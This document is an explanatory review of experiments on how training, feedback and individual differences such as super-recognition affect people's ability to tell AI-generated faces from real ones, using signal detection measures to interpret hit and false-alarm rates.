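# How training, feedback and individual differences affect people's ability to detect synthetic faces and media

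## Measuring detection, and Nightingale and Farid's training experiment of 2022

A synthetic face is an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. It is one kind of deepfake, which is any image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass as authentic. Synthetic faces are free to obtain. Before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old student took one from a public website that shows a new face every time the page reloads, and used it for an invented candidate for Congress. Twitter then verified the candidate's account.

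In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) examined how many people a synthetic face would fool and whether a little training would help. Sophie Nightingale is a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid is a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. Their results were discouraging. Much of the later work on training builds on these results, including experiments with super-recognizers (people who score far above average on tests of recognizing real faces) and experiments that direct attention to a face's overall appearance.

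### How StyleGAN makes a face, and why the face looks typical

Most of the training experiments use faces from StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3, two successive Nvidia models. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or is a photograph of a real person. In *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Farid describes the generator's first attempt as a random array of pixels, which the discriminator easily separates from photographs. The training procedure uses that result to adjust the generator. This repeats until the discriminator can no longer separate generated faces from real ones. After training, the generator can produce new faces from new random numbers without the discriminator.

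StyleGAN2 learned to generate faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 photographs that Nvidia's researchers took from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The generator has no built-in information about what an earring is, or that earrings usually come in pairs. It reproduces regularities in pixels, and where those are lacking it leaves artifacts, the visible flaws that most early detection training taught people to look for. Farid lists mismatched earrings and spectacle frames, and physically impossible shapes in the background. Viewers often miss the background flaws because their gaze moves mainly between the eyes and the mouth. The software also aligns every face the same way, so the eyes are level and the same distance apart in every picture.

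A synthetic face can also differ from a real one by being too ordinary. In the psychological model called face-space, which goes back to work by Valentine in 1991, each face is a point and the dimensions are the ways in which faces vary. The average face is at the centre, with most real faces close to it and distinctive faces farther out, where there are few others. People tend to find faces near the centre familiar and attractive, but hard to remember. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a generator learns the most common features of its training photographs most strongly and may exaggerate them, so its faces cluster closer to the centre than real faces do. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were white, so the researchers expected the effect to be strongest for white faces.

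Miller and colleagues first reanalyzed Nightingale and Farid's data from viewers who had received no training in artifacts. Those viewers judged 69.5% of the white synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the white real ones. For faces of other races, the figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Miller and colleagues use the term AI hyperrealism for cases where people judge some synthetic faces to be real more often than real faces. The effect appeared again when 124 new viewers, all white Americans, saw only the white faces and judged 65.9% of the synthetic ones to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. The viewers who made the most mistakes about synthetic faces also tended to be the most confident.

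The researchers looked for the cause in a further experiment with 610 people. Qualities such as facial proportions, familiarity and memorability differed between the synthetic and real faces, and a machine-learning model that used such qualities classified the faces with high accuracy. The human viewers used some of the same information but misinterpreted it. The pictures therefore contained evidence that training could use, even after the researchers had screened out the obvious flaws.

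Researchers have not settled how far hyperrealism extends beyond StyleGAN2. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no sign of it with faces from diffusion models, which are newer generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step. Viewers called the real faces real more often than they did the synthetic ones, and rated the real faces as slightly more average. Ivory and Nightingale (2026) found no meaningful relationship between a face's averageness and how often people classified it correctly, whether the face was real, GAN-made or diffusion-made, which counts against averageness as the whole explanation for hyperrealism. However, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports strong hyperrealism with faces made in ChatGPT. Viewers correctly identified about 62% of the real images and only about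 20% of the synthetic ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Percentages like these come in pairs for a reason. A viewer who judges a mixture of real and synthetic faces has two rates that matter. The hit rate is the share of synthetic faces that the viewer calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real faces that the viewer wrongly calls synthetic. Signal detection theory, the standard tool for such judgments, combines them into two scores:

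d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

C = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(64%) is about 0.36 and z(36%) is about −0.36. The first score, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well the viewer separates synthetic from real, and is zero at chance. C, the criterion, measures the viewer's general leaning, and is positive if they lean towards answering "real" and negative if they lean towards "synthetic".

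Two invented viewers, Ana and Ben, show why the share of synthetic faces caught is not enough to measure detection. Ana calls 64% of synthetic faces synthetic and makes the same call on 36% of real faces. Her d' is 0.36 + 0.36, or about 0.72, and her C is 0. Ben also catches 64% of the synthetic faces, but he calls 64% of the real ones synthetic too. His d' is 0 and his C is about −0.36. He would have done as well by answering "synthetic" at random 64% of the time, without looking at the faces.

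The main problem in interpreting research on training is that a lesson about fakes makes people suspicious, so they call more things fake and their hit rate rises even if they are no better at telling real from fake. They have improved only if their false-alarm rate does not rise, or rises by less than their hit rate on the z scale.

Experiments usually show real and synthetic faces in equal numbers, which makes people's judgments look more reliable than they would be where synthetic faces are rare. Suppose Ana scrolls through 1,000 profile pictures, of which 10 are synthetic. She flags about 6 of the 10, along with 36% of the 990 real people, which is about 356. Fewer than 2% of the faces she flags are synthetic, although her sensitivity has not changed. If she flagged only 5% of real faces, then with a d' of 0.72 she would catch about 18% of the synthetic ones, so she would flag roughly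 2 fakes and 50 real people. Even a viewer with a d' of 2 and no bias toward either answer, far better than most people in these experiments, would catch 8 of the fakes and flag 157 real people.

Sensitivity (d') can also fall below zero, which ordinarily happens only by chance or when someone mixes up the response buttons. Miller and colleagues calculated a d' of −0.59 for the white faces in Nightingale and Farid's data, and −0.49 for their own new viewers. These people were detecting a difference between real and synthetic faces but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The averages for the ChatGPT faces also give a d' of about −0.5, with a C of nearly 0.6, which indicates a strong bias towards answering "real".

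### Nightingale and Farid's two groups

All of Nightingale and Farid's synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, so their results apply to a generator that was state of the art in 2021 but has since fallen well behind. They used 400 synthetic faces, varied in gender, age and race, and left out any with obvious flaws. *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an early report of the first experiment, describes how the researchers matched each one with a real face. They used a neural network to reduce every face to a compact set of numbers, then searched FFHQ for the real faces with the closest numbers. They chose one of these by hand, avoiding giveaways such as a complex background or other people in the scene. The matching kept viewers from scoring well just because the synthetic faces were, for example, younger on average than the real ones.

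In the first experiment, 315 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each judged 128 faces, one at a time and with no time limit. Half the faces were synthetic, but the viewers did not know the proportion. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly below chance, with a d' of −0.09 and no bias towards either answer. They received no instruction about artifacts, and later writers often describe them as untrained. That is nearly true, though Nightingale and colleagues mention a brief tutorial with examples of synthesized and real faces.

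In the second experiment, 219 new participants began with a short tutorial on specific artifacts that can reveal a synthetic face. After judging each of the 128 faces, they learned whether they had been right. Their average accuracy was 59.0%. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, that corresponds to a d' of about 0.46, so the trained group could tell real faces from synthetic ones to some degree, though less well than the invented Ana.

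People did not improve during the task, despite many rounds of feedback. Their accuracy was about 59% over both the first 64 faces and the last 64. Whatever helped them seems to have been in place early on. That may have been the tutorial alone, but the feedback may also have helped, either by teaching them something in the first few faces only or by keeping them attentive through a long, repetitive task in which they would otherwise have got worse.

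The design cannot separate the effect of the tutorial from that of the feedback, because everyone who saw the tutorial also got the feedback. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, point out that separating them would require randomly assigning people to groups with the tutorial alone, the feedback alone and both. Nightingale and Farid also did not assign people at random between their two experiments. The 219 trained participants may have differed from the 315 untrained ones in ways unrelated to training, so the exact size of the gain, about 11 points, is also uncertain.

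Bray and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is harder to dismiss. Nightingale and Farid removed faces with obvious artifacts from the test, then taught people to look for artifacts. If the tutorial used obvious examples, viewers learned to look for flaws that were mostly absent from the test. In that case, the experiment understates how much the tutorial could help people detect ordinary StyleGAN2 faces. It may still be a fair test of the situation that worries people most, in which a fraudster looks through a batch of faces and keeps the convincing ones.

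### A randomised test of advice

Bray and colleagues, at University College London and Tilburg University, ran an experiment that tested advice and examples without feedback. They recruited 280 people online, mostly young Europeans, and assigned them at random to four groups. The familiarization group saw 20 faces labelled as synthetic before the test. The one-time advice group read a list of ten tell-tale features, each with two illustrations. The repeated advice group read the same list and then saw the names of the features under every test image. The control group got no help and ranked greeting messages instead, so that all four groups had done some task before the test.

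Each participant then judged 20 faces drawn at random from a pool of 50 real and 50 synthetic ones. The synthetic faces were unfiltered StyleGAN2 output, and the real ones were drawn at random from FFHQ. Participants spent an average of 78 seconds per image, including the time they took to explain their answer and mark the parts of the image that had influenced it. The higher-scoring half of participants received a bonus.

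| Group | People | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72 | 59.7% | 51.8% | 31.6% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Familiarization | 65 | 60.5% | 62.0% | 40.4% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| One-time advice | 82 | 64.2% | 62.3% | 34.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Repeated advice | 61 | 64.3% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The d' and C columns come from applying the formulas above to the group averages. They are approximate, because d' should properly be calculated for each person first. Bray and colleagues did that and found no significant difference between the groups in d' or in overall accuracy.

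Hit rates rose from 52% without help to 69% with repeated advice, but false alarms rose too. In the familiarization group, the extra false alarms almost exactly cancelled the benefit. People in that group caught ten more synthetic faces in every hundred than the control group did, but also mistook nine more real faces in every hundred for synthetic ones. Their sensitivity barely changed, but they were more inclined to call a face synthetic. They judged 10.2 of their 20 images to be synthetic, compared with 8.4 in the control group, when about 10 were.

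The results for the advice groups are less clear-cut, and they don't show that advice has no effect. In both groups, hits rose more than false alarms, and accuracy was about four and a half points higher than in the control group. Bray and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect and acknowledge that they would probably have missed a small one. A rough calculation from their published standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about zero to nine points for the gain from one-time advice, which is consistent with a modest benefit and only just excludes a gain as large as Nightingale and Farid's. Bray and colleagues argue that a very small improvement, of perhaps two points, would have little policy value even if a larger experiment could confirm it.

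The two studies also show that accuracy scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Bray and colleagues' control group scored 59.7% with no help, while Nightingale and Farid's viewers needed a tutorial and constant feedback to reach 59.0%. The most likely reason is that Bray and colleagues kept flawed synthetic faces in their set and Nightingale and Farid removed them, though the participants and the real photographs also differed. Among Bray and colleagues' images, accuracy ranged from about 85% on the easiest to 30% on the hardest, and for one image in five most people gave the wrong answer. Participants were about equally confident about every image.

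Some of the advice was much better than the rest. When people cited mismatched earrings as their reason for calling a face synthetic, they were right about eight times for every time they were wrong. The ratio was about five to one for strange clothing fabric and a little over four to one for mismatched glasses. People most often cited accessories that made no sense, and when they did, they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A shorter list might have produced fewer false alarms, but the reliable signs are rare. The four best (mismatched earrings, strange fabric, mismatched glasses and colours bleeding in from the background) figured in only 27% of the answers from people who had read about them.

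These errors are also easy to remove. Bray and colleagues note that a fraudster could correct an earring or a pair of glasses in an image editor, or simply choose another face. Newer generators have made much of that effort unnecessary. Such errors are now far less common, and the most realistic faces no longer show obvious flaws, according to the Australian National University's news release *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*.

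## Five minutes of training for super-recognizers and ordinary viewers

Lessons about artifacts should lose value as generators make fewer visible errors. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing real faces, might cope better, either by noticing smaller errors or by using other cues. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 283 super-recognizers and 381 ordinary viewers on faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator that Nightingale and Farid used. Some people in each group received a five-minute lesson, and the rest received none.

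### Selecting the super-recognizers

The super-recognizers came from a volunteer database at the University of Greenwich. They had already taken three or four tests in which they memorized new faces or decided whether two photographs showed the same person. To qualify, a volunteer had to score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three tests, and at least 1.5 above it on the fourth if they had taken one. About one person in 44 scores two standard deviations above the mean on a single test, and requiring three such scores makes a lucky result unlikely. However, one of the tests was rather easy, and specialists no longer recommend it for identifying super-recognizers. Gray and colleagues think stricter screening might have produced larger differences between the groups.

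There were two kinds of control. Online controls were paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. Database controls came from the Greenwich list, had ordinary scores on the face tests and, like the super-recognizers, took part without pay. In the untrained groups, database controls took about as long to answer as super-recognizers but were no more accurate than the faster online controls. This suggests that keenness and extra time alone don't explain why super-recognizers do well.

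### The lesson and the single-face test

The test used 80 synthetic faces and 80 real ones from FFHQ, without hats, glasses or hands in front of the face. Viewers saw one face at a time and had ten seconds to call it "real" or "not real".

The trained groups first saw six synthetic faces, each with a caption pointing out a flaw, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and saw the six examples again. None of these pictures appeared in the test. As in Nightingale and Farid's experiment, everyone who saw the examples also got feedback, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the two.

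| Group | People | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 63 | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Online controls, untrained | 61 | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 76 | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Online controls, trained | 70 | 51% | 49% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The false-alarm rates come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. Without training, the online controls labeled real faces as synthetic more often than they did the synthetic faces, another example of AI hyperrealism. The 62 database controls did about as badly, with a d' of −0.47. Untrained super-recognizers performed at chance, so they could not identify the synthetic faces but did not show hyperrealism either.

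Training raised sensitivity in both groups, but it only brought ordinary viewers up to chance. Gray and colleagues report the trained ordinary viewers' d' as −0.07, which is almost certainly a misprint for +0.07, because the paper's comparison of the two trained groups adds up only if the value is positive. With either sign, the score does not differ significantly from chance.

The hit rates alone overstate how much the lesson improved detection. C, which measures bias toward one answer, fell from about 0.3 to 0 in both groups, so trained viewers no longer tended to answer "real". Combining each trained group's d' with the C of its untrained counterpart gives a rough estimate of the effect of better sensitivity alone. Super-recognizers would have caught about 52% of the synthetic faces instead of 64%, and ordinary viewers about 38% instead of 51%. The rest of the rise came from a greater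 readiness to answer "synthetic", which also led viewers to flag more real faces. Without that shift, the trained super-recognizers would have flagged about 25% of the real faces instead of 37%.

Gray and colleagues suggest that trained super-recognizers could work alongside detection software, for example in online identity checks. On their own, they would be a weak safeguard. Their scores nearly match those of Ana, the invented viewer in the previous section, so where synthetic faces are rare, nearly all the faces they flagged as synthetic would be real.

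### Choosing between two faces

In a second test, new participants saw a real face and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers matched each pair for apparent gender and ethnicity. Becoming more suspicious does not help in this task, because participants must call exactly one face in each pair synthetic.

Untrained super-recognizers chose correctly 54% of the time, and both untrained control groups did so 42% of the time. Trained super-recognizers scored 64% and trained online controls 48%. Only the trained super-recognizers clearly did better than guessing. The untrained controls picked the real face as the fake more often than not, so a habit of answering "real" can't alone explain hyperrealism.

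Training seems to have helped less here than in the single-face test. Ordinary viewers gained about 0.23 in d', compared with 0.56 for single faces, and super-recognizers gained 0.39, compared with 0.71. A rough 95% interval for the ordinary viewers' gain runs from just above zero to about 0.4. One possible reason for the smaller gains is that everyone had practised on single faces. Gray and colleagues correctly stress that the training worked in a task unlike the one people had practised, but the benefit was perhaps half as large as for single faces.

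The two tests also differ in how many images the lesson helped with. In the single-face test, accuracy on synthetic faces rose by more than ten percentage points for 55 of the 80 images among super-recognizers and for 47 among controls. It fell for only 3 images among super-recognizers and 9 among controls. Gray and colleagues take this as evidence that a few badly flawed pictures did not produce the whole effect. However, a viewer who answers "synthetic" more often will improve on nearly every synthetic face. In the two-face test, where that is impossible, accuracy fell on 20 images among super-recognizers and on 28 among controls. Some of those falls must be due to chance, because each image's score is based on only about 60 answers per group, but the benefit was clearly less consistent across images than the single-face results suggest.

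The gains also depend on the test images containing artifacts. Gray and colleagues compare their results with research on morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people. Training helped people spot morphs that still had blurred hair and jawlines, but when researchers removed such flaws and taught people subtler signs, they found no benefit.

Trained people spent longer on each face. In the single-face test, the average time rose from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds for online controls and from 2.2 to 4.3 seconds for super-recognizers. Gray told Live Science that people judging a face should slow down and inspect its features. The experiments only partly support this advice, because in most groups the slower people were no more accurate. The main exception was the trained controls in the single-face test, where the correlation between time and sensitivity was 0.32. Untrained participants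 did nothing in place of the lesson, so some of the benefit of training may have come from taking more care rather than from knowing about teeth and hairlines.

Everyone took the test immediately after the lesson, and nobody took it again later. Meike Ramon, a specialist in face processing who reviewed the paper before publication, wrote that the training therefore could not count as a lasting intervention. Ramon also pointed out that the trained and untrained participants were different people. Measuring how much an individual improves would require testing the same people before and after the lesson.

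### Do super-recognizers use other cues?

Training improved both groups by similar amounts. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers rely on cues other than artifacts, because a lesson about artifacts should have helped them less than ordinary viewers if they were already finding artifacts by themselves.

The statistical support for this inference is uneven. The difference between the two groups' gains was not significant in either test, but that does not establish that the gains were equal. In the single-face test, super-recognizers gained 0.16 more in d' than controls (95% interval −0.11 to 0.43). Controls gained about 0.56, so super-recognizers probably did not gain much less, which supports the inference. In the two-face test, super-recognizers gained 0.17 more (95% interval −0.16 to 0.49). Controls gained only 0.23 in that test, so super-recognizers could have gained less than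 a third as much or about three times as much.

These intervals also assume that the trained and untrained groups were otherwise alike. The trained super-recognizers scored slightly lower on some of the screening tests, so greater initial ability does not explain their better results. A difference in attention may be a bigger problem. In the single-face test, the researchers excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers for failing attention checks, but only 7 of 83 trained ones. If the remaining untrained super-recognizers were also less attentive, the comparison overstates the benefit of training.

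Even exactly equal gains could have more than one explanation. Super-recognizers might notice strange teeth without knowing that generators produce them, and so learn as much from the lesson as anyone else. They might also already know some of what the lesson teaches, but gain as much because their sharper perception helps them apply it.

### Faces that are too average

Dunn, White and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Too good to be true* (2026) by removing the visible flaws and testing whether super-recognizers still did better. They compared 36 super-recognizers with 89 motivated controls whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Participants judged 200 white faces, half of them synthetic, and rated their confidence in each judgment.

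In *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026), super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and controls 50.7%. The advantage over a more typical sample was larger, at 15%. If that means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, the same as Gray's untrained controls in the two-face test. Super-recognizers therefore have an advantage that does not depend on obvious artifacts, as Gray and colleagues had inferred, but it is small. Some of the best scorers were not super-recognizers.

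To find out what the super-recognizers were responding to, Dunn and colleagues used neural networks trained to recognize people's identities. These networks place each face in a mathematical version of face-space, so researchers can measure its distance from the centre without asking anyone whether it looks average. The synthetic faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. The closer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognizers were to call it synthetic, but controls showed no such pattern. Dolan reports that controls relied heavily on apparent age and often wrongly assumed that an older-looking face was real.

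This correlation may not mean that people notice how average a face is. Synthetic faces are more central on average, so any cue that helps people identify them will tend to make their answers correlate with centrality. The evidence would be stronger if super-recognizers also mistook unusually average real faces for synthetic ones. Results with other generators are another reason for caution. As the previous section described, Ivory and Nightingale found no meaningful link between averageness and correct classification. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) used ChatGPT faces alongside poor-quality webcam photographs, and argued that the typical appearance of white synthetic faces is not enough to explain hyperrealism.

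Super-recognizers were also more often correct when they were more confident, while the controls' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. When the researchers simulated groups by combining the answers of eight people, accuracy rose for super-recognizers but not for controls. Combining answers cancels out individual mistakes, so it helps only when people are right more often than wrong. Organizations that check images may therefore get more use from a small panel of super-recognizers than from a single super-recognizer.

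In a news release about the study, UNSW Sydney, where Dunn works, concludes from the super-recognizers' limited success that people cannot easily learn to spot synthetic faces. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence because the experiment included no training. Dunn told Dolan that the team hopes to use the findings to develop training for everyone.

The advantage may not be specific to faces. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) describes research by Isabel Gauthier's group in which the strongest predictor of success at identifying AI-generated faces was a general ability to recognize objects. People's scores also stayed stable when they retook the test. Gray and colleagues selected super-recognizers using only face tests, but note that such people also tend to do better on some tasks without faces. But the skill does not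 seem to extend to sound. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no evidence that people who were good at detecting synthetic faces were also good at detecting synthetic voices.

### No clear advantage with deepfake video

Before reviewing Gray's paper, Ramon had looked for the same advantage in video and not found it. *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers* (Ramon, Vowels and Groh, 2024) used clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for detection software. In the first experiment, 106 super-recognizers chose the deepfake from a pair of videos. In the second, 68 super-recognizers rated how confident they were that a single video was a deepfake. The comparison groups were members of the public from an earlier experiment and Berlin police officers who did not meet the criteria for super-recognizers.

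With pairs of videos, super-recognizers' odds of a correct answer were about 9% higher than ordinary viewers', but the difference was not significant (p = 0.32). With single videos, they also did slightly better (p = 0.046), but this missed the much stricter threshold of 0.001 that the researchers had set because they were making many comparisons. The officers' results did not correlate significantly with their scores on a demanding face test built from real police images (0.12 for pairs and −0.03 for single videos).

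These results do not rule out a small advantage, and Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that showing there is none would take a different kind of test. The officers judged about 80% of pairs correctly. At that accuracy, a rough 95% interval for super-recognizers runs from about one percentage point worse to nearly four points better, so even its upper end is below the seven-point advantage that Dunn and colleagues found with still images. Super-recognizers could also judge more videos than many of the public participants, and any extra practice should have worked in their favour.

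The researchers suggest that movement may have given everyone enough information to cancel out the super-recognizers' usual advantage with still faces. The kind of fake may also matter, because a deepfake video often alters footage of an actual person and so may lack the overly average face that seems to have helped the super-recognizers in Dunn's experiment.

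## Training on a face's overall appearance, and whether gains last and transfer

A lesson about artifacts helps only with faces that have them. Two teams have instead taught people how synthetic faces differ from real ones in overall appearance, such as being more symmetrical and less memorable. Both teams build on Miller and colleagues' finding that untrained viewers notice many of these differences but draw the wrong conclusions from them, so a lesson may only need to correct those conclusions.

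### DISCERN-AI: correcting misread cues

Seabrooke, Pattni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested a lesson called DISCERN-AI on StyleGAN2 faces. They ran four experiments with 661 people in total and registered their plans in advance. The full lesson takes 15 to 20 minutes, and University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes its three parts:

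- The first part deals with cues that people read backwards. Viewers tend to think that a well-proportioned or familiar-looking face is human, but such faces are more likely to be synthetic. They also distrust memorable faces, which are more likely to be real.
- The second part covers useful cues that people overlook. A polished, high-quality image is more likely to be synthetic, and a distinctive or quirky one is more likely to be real.
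- The third part tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiling, which do not help to separate the two kinds of face.

According to a University of Southampton outline of the project, each block of practice was meant to concentrate on one feature, using faces that show it strongly. Trainees would see real and synthetic faces in mixed order, guess which kind each one was, and then learn the answer. The lesson therefore combines instruction with feedback, as Nightingale and Farid's did, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

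In the first experiment, people took one test before the lesson and another after it. In the second, some people took the lesson and others did a control task, then everyone took one test. The last two used a shortened lesson and a control group, and tested everyone immediately and again 20 days later. Untrained people scored below chance in every experiment, a pattern known as AI hyperrealism. Trained people scored above chance, even after 20 days.

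The news release adds that hit rates rose and false alarms fell, a combination that greater suspicion alone cannot produce.

People who improve from below chance to above it can still be poor at detecting synthetic faces. A d' of 0.2, for example, is above chance but would be of little use to someone checking profile pictures.

The 20-day test, which Gray and colleagues' experiment lacked, shows that people kept some of what they learned from the shortened lesson, though they may have lost some too. People who return for a second test may be more motivated than those who don't, and the control group corrects for this only if similar kinds of people dropped out of both groups.

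### Learning from labelled faces

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) gave people much less instruction. Amy Dawel of the Australian National University led the work and had also worked on Miller's study. Her co-author James Dunn led the super-recognizer experiment on averageness. The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* describes the procedure, which takes about half an hour. Trainees see a face labelled as human or AI-generated, then rate it for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Nobody tells them whether a high rating on each quality suggests a human or an AI-generated face, so they have to learn that from the labels.

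All 45 people in the main study became more accurate on faces that had not appeared in the training. Their mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers were almost perfect. BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) reports a rise from roughly 40% to 80%. If half the test faces were synthetic and viewers favoured neither answer, d' rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. That gain of 2.2 is about four times the gain Gray's ordinary viewers made in the single-face test.

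Part of such a large gain may be easy to obtain when people start below chance. Viewers who are right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time if they reversed every answer, so learning whether each cue indicates a real or a synthetic face could account for about half of an improvement from 40% to 80%. To gain the rest, people would also have to perceive the differences more accurately or combine them better.

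The training also brought people's confidence into line with their accuracy, which it had not matched before. This matters because Miller's least accurate viewers had tended to be the most confident, and because people who can tell when they are unsure know when to look for other evidence.

A separate test–retest study ruled out practice as the cause of the gains. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants, who improved as much as the original group, according to Eric Mah, one of the team's leaders. His colleague Jim Tanaka told MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour. If Tanaka meant percentage points, the gain was smaller than the 40 points that BBC News Brasil reported, but still far larger than the gains from artifact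 lessons. Participants also became faster, so they probably weren't just taking more care. Gray's trainees, who became slower, may have been.

It is less clear whether the six ratings matter or whether seeing enough labelled faces would work just as well, and the test–retest study does not answer this. Clare Sutherland, another member of the team, says in University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that the researchers began to sense which faces looked synthetic as they worked with the images. Their experience suggests that exposure explains at least part of the improvement, although they also knew which qualities to look for.

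Dawel and colleagues hope that attending to a face's overall appearance will work for longer than looking for artifacts. According to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, a software update or a different prompt can remove a particular flaw, but the tendency to generate typical faces may remain. However, the team has tested the training only on StyleGAN faces. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says that the researchers still need to find out whether it works on faces from other generators, and that they are working on making the benefits last.

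This training may not transfer fully. A fraudster can choose a distinctive synthetic face as easily as a flawless one. Many newer generators also work from written prompts, so a user can ask for a crooked nose or an uneven smile.

### From StyleGAN3 to StyleGAN2

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues tested whether training on faces from one generator helps people detect faces from another. They randomly assigned 237 American adults to three kinds of training. One group read a short tutorial on artifacts in accessories, skin and backgrounds. The second looked at sets of three real faces and, after each set, pressed a button to see a synthetic face of the same race and gender, to demonstrate how generators work. The third did both. Everyone took a test before training and after each of two sessions. Each test had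 16 real faces and 16 synthetic ones, eight from StyleGAN2 and eight from StyleGAN3, but all the synthetic faces in the training came from StyleGAN3.

| Test | Synthetic faces correct | Real faces correct | d' | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0% | 64.0% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| After one session | 71.3% | 59.2% | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| After two sessions | 70.0% | 56.8% | 0.70 | −0.18 |

The d' and C columns are approximate because they come from the averages for all three groups. Sensitivity rose after the first session, but people also became more inclined to call any face synthetic. The second session brought no further benefit, and overall accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.4%.

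What people learned seems to have transferred well between StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, two closely related generators trained on the same photographs. Across the three tests, people caught 78.3% of the StyleGAN3 faces but only 50.5% of the StyleGAN2 faces, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to a failure of transfer. But the gap was 31.7 percentage points before training and narrowed to 25.3 points after the first session. The published averages imply that detection rose from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 faces and from about 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 faces. False alarms also rose, but d', which accounts for them, still increased by roughly 0.4 for both.

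The StyleGAN2 faces were probably harder because they came from Nightingale and Farid's collection, which excluded faces with obvious flaws. Chen and colleagues also screened their StyleGAN3 faces, and rated only 510 of 5,000 as high quality, but they deliberately ignored details such as pupils, hair texture and teeth. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the generator and the screening.

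The experiment had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. That seems unlikely, because the untrained group's performance in a similar experiment by Rehman and colleagues, described below, hardly changed between the first and second halves of the test.

Repeated lessons about artifacts may also make people worse at recognizing real faces. In the artifact group, accuracy on real faces fell from 59.1% after the first session to 54% after the second, while the other two groups changed by about one point. The decline was steepest among people in the artifact group who had scored above the median before training. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 75.8% before training to 53.7% at the end, while that of high scorers in the group that saw only the demonstration fell from 77.7% to 71.9%. People selected for a high first score usually do worse the next time, but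 that should affect every group. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artifact group became too suspicious because its lessons contained no real faces. The analysis was exploratory, but it supports including real faces in training, as both DISCERN-AI and Dawel's method do.

More than half of the demonstration group later mentioned at least one of the artifacts in the tutorial, although nobody had taught them about artifacts. Dawel's trainees may likewise have learned about small flaws, as well as symmetry or expressiveness, from the labelled faces.

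### Diffusion models and newer generators

Few experiments have tested training on images from newer generators, and the three described here taught artifacts rather than overall impressions. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a lesson or a coffee break halfway through a test that included faces from StyleGAN2 and one diffusion model.

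| Faces | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 25% | 63% | 25% | 24% |
| Diffusion model | 89% | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Real | 78% | 63% | 79% | 78% |

The percentages show how often people classified each kind of face correctly. For StyleGAN2, the trained group's d' rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. For the diffusion model, it stayed at about 2.0, so greater suspicion could explain why people caught more diffusion faces after the lesson. However, each half of the test contained only four diffusion faces, and most people could already identify them. This left little room for improvement, so the result provides little evidence about how training would work with more convincing images. Across all the faces, the trained group finished 2.8 percentage points ahead of the control group, but the difference was not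 significant.

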